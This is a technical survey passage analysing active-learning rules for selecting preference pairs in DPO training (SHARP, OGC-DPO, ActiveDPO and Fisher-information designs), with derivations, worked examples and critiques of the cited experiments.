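Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*, use gradient size to choose pairs for DPO. They criticise earlier rules, including Muldrew and colleagues', for relying on a guess about which response will win. They instead consider the gradients for both possible outcomes and divide the average of their sizes by the standard deviation of the sizes.

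The resulting score is modeled on the Sharpe ratio, which judges an investment by its return relative to its risk. Here the return is a large gradient, and the risk is that the annotator's answer will produce a small one. The score has two versions: SHARP assumes that either response is equally likely to be preferred, while W-SHARP (weighted SHARP) uses the model's predicted preference, p.

Belakaria and colleagues divide by the standard deviation because they think the average alone would favour the wrong pairs. They imagine a pair of one sensible response and one gibberish response. The gradient would be large if an annotator preferred the gibberish, so the average would be high, but labelling the pair would not produce an informative update. This concern resembles the older warning about outliers.

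Whether the argument works depends on the label probabilities. Suppose the model gives the sensible response a 99% chance of winning. A preference for the gibberish would produce a gradient of size 0.99‖φ‖, but the model gives that label a probability of only 1%, and the average size over both labels is about 0.02‖φ‖. A pair with an equally long φ where each response has a 50% chance of winning would average 0.5‖φ‖, 25 times as much. With W-SHARP's probabilities, the average already puts the gibberish pair near the bottom, unless its φ is exceptionally long.

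SHARP assumes that an annotator is equally likely to choose either answer, even when one is gibberish. The average is then 0.5‖φ‖ for both the gibberish pair and the tie, so the objection to using the average alone is correct. But the problem comes from that assumption, and a more realistic probability would solve it without a standard deviation.

The standard deviation also doesn't help before the model has learned to rank the pair. Early in DPO, the implicit rewards of both responses are close to zero, even if one of them is gibberish. The two possible gradients are then almost equal in size, so their standard deviation is tiny and the pair gets an extremely high score.

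### Both versions reduce to the smallest margin

Belakaria and colleagues derive formulas that avoid computing gradients for every pair in the pool, which they present as a way to save time and memory. The two possible gradients for a pair are multiples of each other, and the length of the gradient cancels when the average is divided by the standard deviation. This cancellation also removes φ from the score, and their equations can be simplified further.

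The sizes (1 − p)‖φ‖ and p‖φ‖ differ by |2p − 1| ‖φ‖. With even odds, the standard deviation is half of this difference and the average is ‖φ‖/2. Since 2p − 1 equals tanh(Δ/2),

SHARP = 1 / |2p − 1| = coth(|Δ|/2).

With probabilities p and 1 − p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) times the difference and the average is 2p(1 − p)‖φ‖, so

W-SHARP = 2√(p(1 − p)) / |2p − 1| = 1 / sinh(|Δ|/2).

Here tanh, coth and sinh are hyperbolic functions. Both scores are infinite at a tie and fall steadily as the absolute margin grows, SHARP towards 1 and W-SHARP towards 0. They therefore rank any pool in the same order as the smallest-margin rule. Belakaria and colleagues do not state this, but it follows from their definitions.

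| Pair | Absolute margin | SHARP | W-SHARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 10.03 | 9.98 |
| C | 0.5 | 4.08 | 3.96 |
| D | 2 | 1.31 | 0.85 |
| B | 3 | 1.10 | 0.47 |

Pair A ranks first, although neither label would change the parameters much. Its two possible gradients have sizes 0.10 and 0.12, and the ratio is high because these sizes are similar, even though both are small. Ignoring scale makes more sense in finance, where an investor can borrow to enlarge a small, steady return. Labeling A uses as much of the developer's budget as labeling C.

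SHARP also depends on p, the guess that Belakaria and colleagues wanted to avoid. It assumes both labels are equally likely when it averages the gradients, but the sizes of those gradients come from p, and only p remains in the formula after φ cancels. Like any margin rule, SHARP cannot rank pairs while all the margins are zero.

### Experiments with SHARP

Belakaria and colleagues tested both versions on GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B, using existing human preferences from HH-RLHF and from SHP, which consists of Reddit posts and comments. They first trained each model on the dataset with supervised learning. In the DPO phase, they used the selection rule to score 384 pairs at a time and updated the model once on the 64 highest-scoring pairs. Each run used 28,672 training pairs over 448 updates.

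GPT-4o compared the trained models' responses with the ones that people had preferred in the dataset, judging each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Both versions won more often than ordinary DPO in all six combinations of model and dataset, by up to 5%. On test data, their implicit rewards also tended to reach higher accuracy sooner.

The experiments compared SHARP only with ordinary DPO, which served as random selection because everything except data selection was the same. They did not include the largest-margin rule, the average gradient size without the standard deviation, or any rule that uses the length of φ. Since SHARP ranks pairs the same way as the smallest-margin rule, the results are evidence for choosing near-ties over random pairs, in agreement with Yang and colleagues, but not for using gradients.

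These results add something to Yang and colleagues' evidence because the labels came from people instead of a reward model. If unreliable human labels made near-ties useless, SHARP should have done worse than random selection on HH-RLHF, but it did not. People may have found many of the model's near-ties easy to judge. Updating after every 64 pairs also limits the cold-start problem, since only the first of the 448 batches has no margins to rank.

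SHARP and W-SHARP performed similarly. Belakaria and colleagues suggest that using the implicit reward as a prior brings no further gain in this setting, and that making no assumption about the winner may help in assessing risk. A simpler explanation is that, according to their formulas, the two versions select the same 64 pairs when given the same model and the same 384 pairs. Any difference between their results must therefore come from other sources, such as randomness in training.

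### Taking the label probability from another model

The other way to avoid an average of zero is to get the label probabilities from a separate source. A similar problem arises in regression, where a model predicts a number. If the model's own prediction is used as the expected answer, the expected error is zero, and so is the gradient. Expected Model Change Maximization, which Cai and colleagues proposed in 2013, therefore uses an ensemble of models trained on resampled data. *Active Learning for Optimal Experimental Design in Machine Learning-Based Building Energy System* (2026) notes that the computation required grows in proportion to the number of models, and that a gradient may poorly predict the eventual change in a deep network.

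*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses separate models to predict preference labels. Its method, OGC-DPO, trains one language model towards several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, when annotators judge each objective separately. Each judgement counts towards the label budget, so the method has to choose both a pair and the objective to judge it on.

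For each objective, Vu and colleagues use a model they call an estimator to predict q, the frequency with which annotators would choose the first response. We write this prediction as q̂. (Their paper swaps the letters, using q for the language model's prediction and p for the estimator's.) Replacing q with q̂ in the formula for the average update gives an expected update of (q̂ − p)φ, which is zero only if the estimator and the language model make the same prediction or φ is zero.

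Suppose that, in the example, annotators value both qualities equally and the estimator has learned this. The gap between p and q̂ is then 0.30 for C, 0.10 for D, 0.02 for A and zero for B. A developer who knew the correct weights would want the pairs in this order. But if the estimator had the same mistaken weights as the language model, every gap would be zero, and the method could not distinguish the pairs.

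The average of the squared gradient length shows how this differs from expected gradient length. For any estimate q̂, it is

[(p − q̂)² + q̂(1 − q̂)] ‖φ‖².

The first term comes from the disagreement between the language model and the estimator, and the second from the randomness of the label. If the language model supplies its own label probabilities, q̂ equals p and the first term vanishes, so expected gradient length depends only on the second. OGC-DPO keeps only the first term. Vu and colleagues note that when p and q̂ are both 0.5, their score is zero even though the label is as uncertain as it can be.

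Expected gradient length can keep selecting pairs on which annotators are evenly split and the model already predicts an even split. OGC-DPO avoids these pairs, but it also avoids pairs about which the language model and the estimator have learned equally little, even though labeling them might provide information that both lack.

### How OGC-DPO selects a batch

Each estimator is a small set of extra trainable weights on a frozen copy of a language model. It trains with DPO on the labels for its own objective. With K objectives and a budget of B labels per round, a round goes as follows:

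1. The current language model writes responses to a batch of prompts, and these form the pool.
2. For each pair, compute p, φ and each estimator's q̂. All the objectives share the same φ, so one gradient calculation per pair is enough.
3. In the first round, choose B/K pairs at random for each objective, because the estimators have learned nothing yet.
4. In later rounds, choose the combination of pair and objective with the highest score. Record its direction as partly covered for that objective, recompute the scores, and repeat until there are B choices.
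5. Obtain the labels, update the estimators, and continue training the language model on the new labels.

The score for objective k is

|p − q̂ₖ| × √(φᵀ Vₖ⁻¹ φ).

The first factor is the gap between the language model and the estimator. The second uses the matrix Vₖ, which records the expected gradients of earlier choices for objective k. This factor shrinks when those gradients pointed in a similar direction to φ. Vₖ is a version of the design matrix, and each objective has its own, so a pair that adds little on helpfulness can still score highly on harmlessness.

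Before computing the score, Vu and colleagues compress φ to 4,096 dimensions and scale it to a length of one, to remove the influence of response length and gradient scale. OGC-DPO therefore uses the direction of φ but, like SHARP, discards its length.

Coverage builds up slowly under these settings. The second factor is 1 for a direction that no earlier choice has covered. If every earlier choice had a gap of 0.3 and pointed in the same direction as the new pair, halving the factor would take about 33 choices. The gap therefore largely determines the ranking early in selection. Vu and colleagues prove that choosing one query at a time achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain in a measure of coverage, but they point out that this does not guarantee anything about the quality of the trained model.

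The method tends to select pairs on which the objectives conflict. If one estimator gives the first response a 90% chance and another gives it 20%, the gap between p and at least one of them must be 0.35 or more. Conflicting pairs made up 50% to 60% of the selections on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. When Vu and colleagues excluded them, the average reward fell in all nine of their settings. In one of their examples, both responses refuse to help with a phishing website, but one also offers legitimate help with collecting user data, which makes it much more helpful and slightly less harmless. However, a large gap doesn't show that the model can improve. If the model has already reached the best compromise between two objectives, labels for each will keep pulling it in opposite directions.

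### Results for OGC-DPO

Vu and colleagues trained three language models on each of three datasets, using 300 labels per round for six rounds. PKU-SafeRLHF has two objectives, UltraFeedback has four and HelpSteer has five. Public reward models supplied the labels and also scored the results. The table gives the average reward over all objectives, first for random selection and then for OGC-DPO:

| Dataset | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
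|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 9.37, 10.72 | 8.27, 8.71 | 9.42, 9.66 |
| UltraFeedback | 79.69, 80.01 | 78.05, 78.70 | 75.22, 75.46 |
| HelpSteer | 69.46, 69.55 | 69.38, 69.67 | 67.86, 67.97 |

OGC-DPO had the highest average in every setting, ahead of random selection, ActiveDPO and APO, a method that selects by uncertainty. GPT-4o also compared the trained models' responses with those of the initial models. By this measure, OGC-DPO came first in six of the nine settings. Its clearest advantage was with Llama on PKU-SafeRLHF, where it won 76.4% of comparisons against the initial model, while random selection won 66.5%.

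Many of the other gains are small, and the reported standard deviations measure variation across three evaluation seeds, not repeated training runs. With Qwen on HelpSteer, the lead over random selection was 0.09, with standard deviations of about 0.15.

The simulated labels on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer may also have been close to random. The first response wins with probability σ(R₁ − R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the reward model's raw scores. For these two datasets, the scores printed in the paper are the raw scores multiplied by 100. In one example, the prompt is a question about which is clothing, a banana or a cabbage. The answer "Banana is clothing" scores 16 for following instructions, and the answer that neither is clothing scores 81. The raw difference is 0.65, so if the researchers applied the formula as written, the wrong answer would win 34% of the time. In another example, two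 rewrites of a story have helpfulness scores of 73 and 66, and the higher-scoring one would win 52% of the time.

With labels like these, an accurate estimator would predict close to 0.5 for almost every pair. The gap |p − q̂| would then be largest where the language model is most confident, so OGC-DPO would behave much like the largest-margin rule, discounted for coverage. PKU-SafeRLHF is a better test because its raw differences are often several points, which makes its labels more consistent.

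The comparison with ActiveDPO and APO is further complicated because those methods have each selected pair labelled on every objective. On HelpSteer, 300 labels therefore cover only 60 pairs per round, while OGC-DPO and random selection can spread them over as many as 300. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that a budget based on pairs would be more appropriate if one annotation returned all the labels at once. Random selection is therefore the fairer comparison, but OGC-DPO's advantage over it could come from the gap, the coverage factor or both, and none of the experiments separates them.

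The estimators matter. When Vu and colleagues skipped the estimators' initial training on the first round of labels, Llama's average reward was lower in every round on all three datasets. But that first round provides only 150 labels per objective on PKU-SafeRLHF and 60 on HelpSteer, and Vu and colleagues say the estimators' accuracy needs more analysis.

All of their experiments had at least two objectives. An estimator can then learn what annotators want on one objective while the language model balances all of them, so p and q̂ can naturally differ. If there were only one objective, both would learn from the same labels, and much of the gap could come from differences in training, such as the number of steps, rather than from something only the estimator had learned about annotators.

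## Choosing pairs whose gradients differ from those already labelled

OGC-DPO lowers a pair's score if its gradient points in a direction that earlier choices have covered. ActiveDPO, proposed by Lin and colleagues, relies mainly on this kind of discount. It scores a pair by how much its difference gradient φ differs from those of the pairs already chosen, without using the margin or a predicted label.

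Labels on similar pairs partly repeat one another. If annotators have already judged many pairs in which one response is more complete than the other, another such pair adds little information, even if its gradient is large. A pair whose responses differ in politeness would give information about a parameter that the earlier labels hardly affected.

### The design matrix

ActiveDPO keeps a record of the directions that the chosen pairs have covered. This record is the design matrix,

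V = λI + Σ φφᵀ,

where the sum runs over the chosen pairs and λI is a small multiple of the identity matrix. Each φφᵀ is a square matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the ith and jth entries of φ, so a pair adds most to V in the direction of its own φ. The λI term makes it possible to invert V before the chosen pairs have covered every direction. A candidate pair's score is

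√(φᵀV⁻¹φ).

This score is the length of φ, reduced in directions that the chosen pairs already cover, because V⁻¹ gives little weight to the directions in which V is large. Before the first choice, V is λI, so the score is proportional to the ordinary length of φ. If λ is 1 and every chosen pair has the same φ of length 1, the score of another such pair falls to half its initial value after three choices and to a quarter after fifteen.

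In the two-parameter example, suppose λ is 1 and annotators have already labelled one pair whose φ is (3, 0), the same as B's. V is then diagonal, with entries 10 and 1. A difference in completeness now counts for about a third of its size, while a difference in politeness counts in full. The scores are 0.12 for A, 0.95 for B, 2.01 for C and 2.10 for D. The rule therefore picks D, and B comes third even though it has the longest gradient in the pool.

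The score also estimates how wrong the current margin could be. In a linear model, the error in a pair's margin is the sum of the errors in the weights, each multiplied by the matching entry of φ. If earlier labels provide little information about the politeness weight, the margins of pairs that differ in politeness are unreliable. Suppose again that annotators value both qualities equally. The current margins are off by 0.1 for A, 0 for B, and 2 for C and D. The scores are close to these errors for every pair except B, whose margin happens to be right, though a single earlier label could not have established that.

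### One round of ActiveDPO

A round goes as follows:

1. The current language model writes 3,000 new responses, three per prompt, which form 3,000 pairs.
2. Compute the gradient of each response's implicit reward and subtract within each pair to get φ. Recompute φ for the pairs from earlier rounds too, so that V and the new candidates come from the same model.
3. Choose the pair with the highest score, add its φφᵀ to V, and score the remaining pairs again. Repeat until there are 50 choices.
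4. Send the 50 pairs to the annotator.
5. Train the current model on the new labels with DPO.

V depends on φ but not on the labels, so the method can update it before anyone has judged a pair. If the developer picks D in the example, C's score falls from 2.01 to 0.96, because D has covered much of the same difference in politeness. B's score falls only from 0.95 to 0.91. A margin rule doesn't adjust scores for the pairs already picked. Two near-duplicate pairs have nearly equal margins, so if one ranks high enough for the batch, the other probably does too.

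ActiveDPO also avoids the cold-start problem, because the difference gradients already vary from pair to pair when DPO begins.

Lin and colleagues emphasise that φ comes from the language model being trained. In DPO, this model is also the reward model, so a better estimate of the reward improves the model's responses without a separate stage of reinforcement learning. They criticise earlier methods, including Muldrew and colleagues', for relying on a separate reward model or on selection that is independent of the language model. This criticism is unfair to Muldrew and colleagues, who compute margins from the implicit reward of the model they are training.

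ActiveDPO also trains differently from Muldrew and colleagues' method, which returns to the original weights in each round and trains on every label so far. ActiveDPO continues from the latest weights and trains only on the newest 50 labels. This saves computing, but a poor batch can have more effect because it isn't mixed with earlier labels.

### Making the gradients affordable

A full gradient has one entry per parameter, which is 7 billion for Llama-2-7B. Gradients for 3,000 responses would contain 21 trillion numbers, and V would have too many entries for any computer to store.

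ActiveDPO first reduces the size of the gradients with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The gradient with respect to these matrices is 1% to 2% of the size of the full model. ActiveDPO then multiplies each LoRA gradient by a random matrix to compress it to 8,192 numbers. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, this random projection approximately preserves the inner products between gradients, and the score depends on the gradients only through those inner products. The projected gradients for a round take up about 100 megabytes, and V has 67 million entries.

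*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) had already projected LoRA gradients to 8,192 dimensions. It used them to find training examples that resemble a few examples of a target task, which is nearly the opposite of looking for pairs unlike those already chosen.

Choosing pairs in batches reduces computation further, because the developer computes gradients and retrains the model once for every 50 labels instead of once for every label. However, the first answers in a batch cannot influence the later choices in that batch. Updating V within the batch keeps the choices diverse, but it cannot replace what the model would have learned from those answers.

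Most of the remaining computation is in running the language model. Lin and colleagues note that a margin rule needs only forward passes, which compute the responses' probabilities, while ActiveDPO also needs backward passes, which compute the gradients. They consider the backward passes worthwhile because human labels usually cost much more than computing.

### Response length and unit-norm scaling

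ActiveDPO scales the gradients to length 1 before computing the scores, to stop response length from affecting the choice. Lin and colleagues give opposite accounts of this effect. When introducing the scaling, they say that longer responses have smaller gradients, so the unscaled rule would favour short responses, but when reporting their experiments, they say that longer responses have larger gradients, so it would favour long ones. An earlier version of the paper gave the first explanation in both places.

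The first explanation comes from Xia and colleagues, whose loss averages over the tokens in a response. Averaging many token gradients that point in different directions tends to give a short vector, and they found that gradients did get shorter as responses got longer. But the implicit reward in DPO sums over tokens, so its gradient tends to grow with response length. The second explanation is therefore more likely for ActiveDPO, unless its software averages over tokens.

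Scaling changes the choice in the example:

| Pair | φ | Score, unscaled | Score, φ scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| B | (3, 0) | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| C | (0.5, 2) | 2.01 | 0.97 |
| D | (2, 2) | 2.10 | 0.74 |

Both columns use the same V, although with scaled gradients it would take nine earlier pairs like B to produce that V, because each adds only 1. The rule now picks C instead of D because C's gradient points almost entirely towards politeness, while half the squared length of D's gradient lies in the direction that earlier pairs have covered.

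C is also the more useful choice if annotators value both qualities equally. The margins of C and D are off by the same amount, but the model's predicted preference is off by 30 points for C and only 10 for D. Scaling leads to the better choice without using either probability, because the large difference in completeness that lowers D's scaled score also happens to make its label easy to predict.

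The disadvantage of dividing φ by its length is that a trivial difference between responses gets as much influence as a substantial one. Pair A's two responses are almost the same, so neither label would change the parameters much, yet scaling moves the pair from last place to third, ahead of B.

Lin and colleagues may have avoided this problem. They write that they normalise "all the gradients", which could mean φ itself or the gradients of the two responses before subtraction. If they normalise the responses' gradients first, two nearly identical responses still give a short φ and a low score. The length of φ would then depend only on the angle between the two gradients.

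### The error bound

Lin and colleagues justify the score with a bound on the error in the model's margins. Write Δ for a pair's current margin and Δ* for its true margin, the one that governs annotators' choices. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|Δ − Δ*| ≤ ν √(φᵀV⁻¹φ) + ε

for every pair and in every round. The factor ν is the same for all pairs, and ε is an error term that shrinks as the network gets wider. A low score therefore guarantees that the model's margin is nearly right, within the limits set by ν and ε. A high score means that the margin could be badly wrong, though it may be correct.

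The result extends a theorem from *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024), which shares four authors with ActiveDPO. In a dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses two options, sees which one wins, and tries to find the best option while choosing few bad ones. One of the paper's algorithms takes the option with the highest estimated reward and pairs it with the one whose estimated reward plus uncertainty is highest. ActiveDPO keeps the uncertainty and drops the reward. Dropping the reward makes sense if showing annotators a bad response does no harm, but the rule may then use labels to compare two bad responses.

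The proof relies on several assumptions that language models do not meet:

- The reward model is a fully connected network, and it is extremely wide. In such a network, the gradients hardly change during training, so the proof can treat the current gradients as if they were the initial ones.
- The true reward of every response lies between −1 and 1. No margin can then exceed 2, and annotators can never favour a response more than 88% of the time, even over gibberish.
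- The training loss includes a penalty for moving the parameters away from their initial values. The experiments use the ordinary DPO loss instead and adjust β.

Language models are transformers, not fully connected networks. Lin and colleagues explain that their analysis needs two results about very wide networks. Other researchers have proved the first result for transformers, which is that the inner products between gradients stay constant during training. Nobody has a general proof of the second, which is that the trained network's predictions behave like a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model of an unknown function. Lin and colleagues call this missing proof the main theoretical gap, but they cite experiments that suggest the result holds. In the main text, they say they argue for extending the bound's conclusions to transformers, but in the appendix they say only that they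 could potentially do so, and they leave the extension to future work.

The method recomputes the gradients in every round, but in the theory they stay constant. If they did so in practice, the developer could compute them once for each pair and reuse them. Recomputing them helps only to the extent that the network departs from the theory.

A label gives more information about the margin when the logistic curve is steep. The slope at a given margin is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a tie and 0.105 at a margin of 2. The score does not include p because Verma and colleagues' proof replaces each pair's slope with the smallest slope that any pair could have, which keeps the bound valid for all of them. With rewards between −1 and 1, this understates the information in a label by at most a factor of about 2.4. Replacing the slopes matters much more when margins are larger. B's margin is 3, where the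 slope is only 0.045, so its label carries less than a fifth as much information as a tie with the same φ.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) similarly criticises other methods, including APO, the uncertainty-based method in Vu and colleagues' experiments. It argues that these methods' guarantees mainly concern the worst case and do not adapt to how hard a particular set of preferences is to learn. It proposes favouring near-ties, which would make the rule depend on the margin again.

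Even if all the assumptions held, the bound would not show that ActiveDPO trains a better model than random selection, because it limits the error in each margin given the pairs chosen so far and does not compare ways of choosing them. The bound also applies to the unscaled gradient. It is tighter when φ is short, and scaling every φ to length 1 discards that information.

### How far ahead the score looks

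Lin and colleagues call their score forward-looking because, they argue, a pair's gradient shows which way and how far training on that pair would move the parameters. The gradient of the loss, (p − Y)φ, does show this, but their score omits the residual, p − Y, which affects both the direction and the size of the step.

The score therefore measures how new a direction is, not how large an update to expect. If we scale φ to length 1, pairs with φ = (0.2, 0.2) and φ = (20, 20) both get the same score as D, 0.74, because all three gradients point in the same direction. But the expected gradient length is 0.14 for the first pair, 0.59 for D, and almost zero for the second pair, because the model is practically certain of the second pair's label.

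The best reply is that p is a poor guide early in training. At the start of DPO, p is 0.5 for every pair, so both possible residuals have the same size and leaving them out loses no information. Later, the model may be confident and wrong. Yang and colleagues' model was wrong on more than a third of the pairs it was surest about. Expected gradient length gives a confident error a low score because the model considers the surprising label unlikely. ActiveDPO can still select that pair if its gradient points in a new direction. Preparing for the worst case is reasonable for a developer who does not trust the model's probabilities.

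ActiveDPO does look ahead in one respect, by updating V after each choice without waiting for the label. It can do this because the label's value does not affect coverage. It then chooses the next pair based partly on what the previous one will cover. Margins, by contrast, stay the same until the model is trained again.

But covering a direction does not necessarily improve the model. As with expected gradient length, C would still have the highest scaled score if annotators cared only about completeness. Its labels would then confirm that politeness does not matter, which could be worth knowing, but they would not improve weights that were already correct. Lin and colleagues claim that their rule selects the pairs with the largest potential improvement. This is defensible if "potential" means the largest error the bound allows, but not if it means the improvement a developer should expect.

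Expected gradient length keeps selecting pairs on which annotators are evenly split, but ActiveDPO stops selecting them once it has labelled enough pairs with gradients in a similar direction. Because it ignores the labels, it stops just as soon when they are noisy and a few more would help. It may also favour outliers, the problem that Settles and Craven raised, because a strange response is likely to have an unusual gradient.

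### Results against three other rules

Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B. The two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts from the TLDR dataset and writing long answers to questions from WebGPT. Each model first had one epoch (one pass through the data) of supervised training. In every round, it then trained for four epochs on the 50 newly labelled pairs.

The ActiveDPO paper compares its method with random selection, with Muldrew and colleagues' Active Preference Learning, and with APO, which Das et al. proposed in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* and which collects labels where uncertainty is highest. The reward model that labelled the pairs for each task also scored the trained model's responses to 100 prompts, so the results show how efficiently each rule raises that reward model's scores. If the reward model has a flaw, such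 as a bias towards long answers, a rule that helps the language model exploit it will look better than it should.

Lin and colleagues report that ActiveDPO consistently led to higher average rewards than the other rules, but say in a footnote that it finished about level with them on TLDR with Llama-2-7B. They add that selection rules tend to perform more similarly on larger models and on very noisy datasets. Llama-2-7B was the largest model they tested and is small by current standards, so the gains may be smaller still on the models developers train today. However, the three models they tested also come from different families, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. The trained models' win rates against their initial versions showed a similar pattern, with ActiveDPO generally ahead in the last few rounds.

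Active Preference Learning did well on Gemma but worse than random selection on Llama, where it started strongly on both tasks before falling behind. Lin and colleagues suggest that as the reward improves, more of the pairs with large margins are ones the model already ranks correctly, so it learns little from their labels.

This explanation of the decline is plausible and fits Yang and colleagues' view that large margins are useful mainly at the beginning. But it doesn't explain a good result from the first batch, because the method chooses that batch while every margin is still zero. An early lead must come from the entropy filter, if they used it, or from chance.

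The training procedure may also have contributed to the decline. In these experiments, the model trained for four epochs on a batch of 50 confidently ranked pairs, with no earlier labels mixed in. Yang and colleagues suspected that large-margin pairs cause overfitting, and this procedure would make any overfitting worse.

The comparison between ActiveDPO and APO is less informative than the one with random selection. Lin and colleagues say that the methods differ only in how they select pairs, but they explain in another footnote that their version of APO does not generate new responses as the model improves. ActiveDPO's lead over APO could therefore come from its newer responses.

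### Different models need different pairs

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the same preference data suits every model. They divided a supervised training set into two clusters of similar examples and trained a copy of Gemma-2B on each. They then divided preference data into three clusters in the same way and used DPO to train each copy separately on each cluster. The second preference cluster produced the highest win rate of the three for one copy and the lowest for the other.

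The two copies had the same architecture and original weights, so the difference must come from their supervised training. Lin and colleagues infer that each copy needed data to fill the gaps left by that training. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that a pair can help one model and harm another, and is a good reason to avoid rules that score pairs without using the model being trained.

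The experiment is not evidence for gradients in particular, because a margin from the implicit reward also depends on the model. It would be a better test of ActiveDPO if it had scored the three clusters with each copy's gradients and checked whether the scores predicted which cluster would help.

### Do gradients add anything to diversity?

ActiveDPO may outperform random selection because the gradients identify what the model still has to learn, or simply because it chooses pairs that are unlike one another. A developer could get that kind of variety with less computation by representing each pair with a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that captures a text's meaning, and using the embeddings in V instead of φ.

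If ActiveDPO scales φ itself to length 1, its score measures only coverage. Without V, every pair would have the same score, and the rule would select pairs at random. The useful test is therefore to keep the rule and replace the gradients with other features. Lin and colleagues did not report such a test.

In ActiveDPO's experiments, scaling φ improved results on WebGPT with Gemma-2B but made little difference on TLDR. ActiveDPO attributes the small effect on TLDR to the more uniform length of the summaries. The length of φ therefore seems to have been unhelpful or harmful in these experiments, even though it is part of both the error bound and the expected size of an update.

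They also varied the size of the projection and found that performance suffered below 8,192 dimensions and did not improve above that. This suggests that the rule needs fairly accurate inner products between gradients, but compressing sentence embeddings too far would also make it harder to tell similar pairs from different ones. Neither experiment separates the effect of using gradients from the effect of choosing diverse pairs.

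In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) made a controlled comparison of this kind for a different problem, choosing instruction examples that resemble a small sample from a target task. They kept the selection procedure fixed and changed only how they represented the examples, using gradients, a language model's hidden states, or sentence embeddings. With each representation, they selected between 500 and 10,000 examples to train Llama-2-7B for five tasks.

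Gradients gave the lowest loss on the sample at every budget and the best performance on three of the five tasks. They were also the only representation for which closeness to the sample reliably predicted loss after training. This supports the idea that gradients contain information about learning that the other features lack.

However, a lower loss did not always mean better task performance. When Nayak and colleagues took 500 examples from the tenth of the pool closest to the sample, embeddings did better than gradients on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher loss. When they drew from a different pool, hidden states and embeddings matched or beat gradients on task performance.

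Their problem is easier for gradient-based methods in one respect, because the sample shows which directions matter. ActiveDPO has no such sample and treats every uncovered direction as equally worth exploring. Ten rounds of 50 labels can cover at most 500 of the 8,192 dimensions, so most remain uncovered, including many that may be unrelated to what annotators prefer.

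## Choosing pairs by Fisher information

Rules based on Fisher information come from experimental design, the branch of statistics that plans which measurements to take when each is expensive. They account for how predictable a label is, which ActiveDPO's score leaves out, and for what earlier labels have covered, which expected gradient length leaves out.

### The information in one comparison

Fisher information measures how precisely an observation can pin down a model's parameters. It is the average, over the possible outcomes, of the loss gradient multiplied by its own transpose. For a preference pair, the loss gradient is (p − Y)φ, so this product is (p − Y)²φφᵀ. If the first response wins with probability p, the average of (p − Y)² is

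p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p),

and the information in one comparison is p(1 − p)φφᵀ.

The information does not depend on the label Y, so a developer can compute it before anyone judges the pair. For a linear reward, the information equals the curvature of the loss, which is the same whichever response wins. This curvature sets how precisely the data determine the weights, so the winner affects the estimated weights but not how much more certain they become. In a neural network, the curvature has a second term that depends on the winner, but this term averages to zero under the model's own predictions.

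Ties are not always the most informative pairs, even though they maximize the factor p(1 − p). Two nearly identical responses have a margin near zero, but their φ is also near zero, so comparing them gives little information. In the running example, completeness has a weight of 1, so when two responses differ only in completeness, their margin Δ equals that difference. The information from such a pair is Δ²p(1 − p), which is zero at a tie, peaks at a margin of about 2.4, where the model is 92% confident, and then declines. Differences in politeness do not affect the current margin, so a larger difference always gives more information.

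### The gain from one more pair

The information from separate labels adds up. Write M for the total so far, plus a small multiple of the identity:

M = λI + Σ p(1 − p)φφᵀ.

This is the design matrix with each pair weighted by p(1 − p). After many labels, the likely values of the parameters fill an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to 1/√det M. A D-optimal design chooses pairs to make the determinant of M as large as possible, and so the ellipsoid as small as possible. One more pair raises the logarithm of the determinant by

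log(1 + p(1 − p)φᵀM⁻¹φ).

If the uncertainty about the parameters is Gaussian, half of this is the expected information gain in the Bayesian sense.

Suppose that M is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, so earlier labels say much more about completeness than about politeness. The four example pairs then score as follows:

| Pair | p(1 − p) | φᵀM⁻¹φ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.247 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
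| B | 0.045 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.235 | 4.03 | 0.67 |
| D | 0.105 | 4.40 | 0.38 |

The rule picks C. Pair D covers slightly more new ground, but the model can predict its label more easily than C's. Pair A's label is the least predictable, but its responses hardly differ. After the developer chooses C, the gain from pair D falls to 0.22, while a second pair like C would still add 0.40.

ActiveDPO's unweighted design matrix reached the values 10 and 1 after one earlier pair like B. With the weight, reaching them takes about 22 such pairs, because under the model's predictions each of their labels adds little information on average.

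Other designs summarise M differently. A-optimality minimises the average variance of the estimated parameters, which is proportional to the sum of the diagonal entries of M⁻¹. Doubling the information about completeness, from 10 to 20, and doubling the information about politeness, from 1 to 2, both double the determinant, so they are equally good under D-optimality. But the completeness gain reduces the summed variance by only 0.05, while the politeness gain reduces it by 0.5. A-optimality therefore favours the least precisely estimated parameters more strongly, but it also depends on the units of each feature. D-optimality doesn't depend on units, apart from the effect of the λI term, so it avoids the scale problem that affects expected gradient length. G-optimality minimises the largest value of φᵀM⁻¹φ over the pairs of interest, to reduce the uncertainty of the least certain prediction.

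### Last-layer features and whole batches

A large network has too many parameters for M to be practical. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, avoid this by computing the information for the last layer only. Their method, active reward modeling, uses a frozen language model to turn each prompt and response into an embedding. A small network with three hidden layers of 64 units turns the embedding into a reward. The last layer is linear, so they treat its 64 inputs as features and let φ be the difference between the two responses' features. M is then only 64 by 64. When the labels arrive, they retrain the whole small network.

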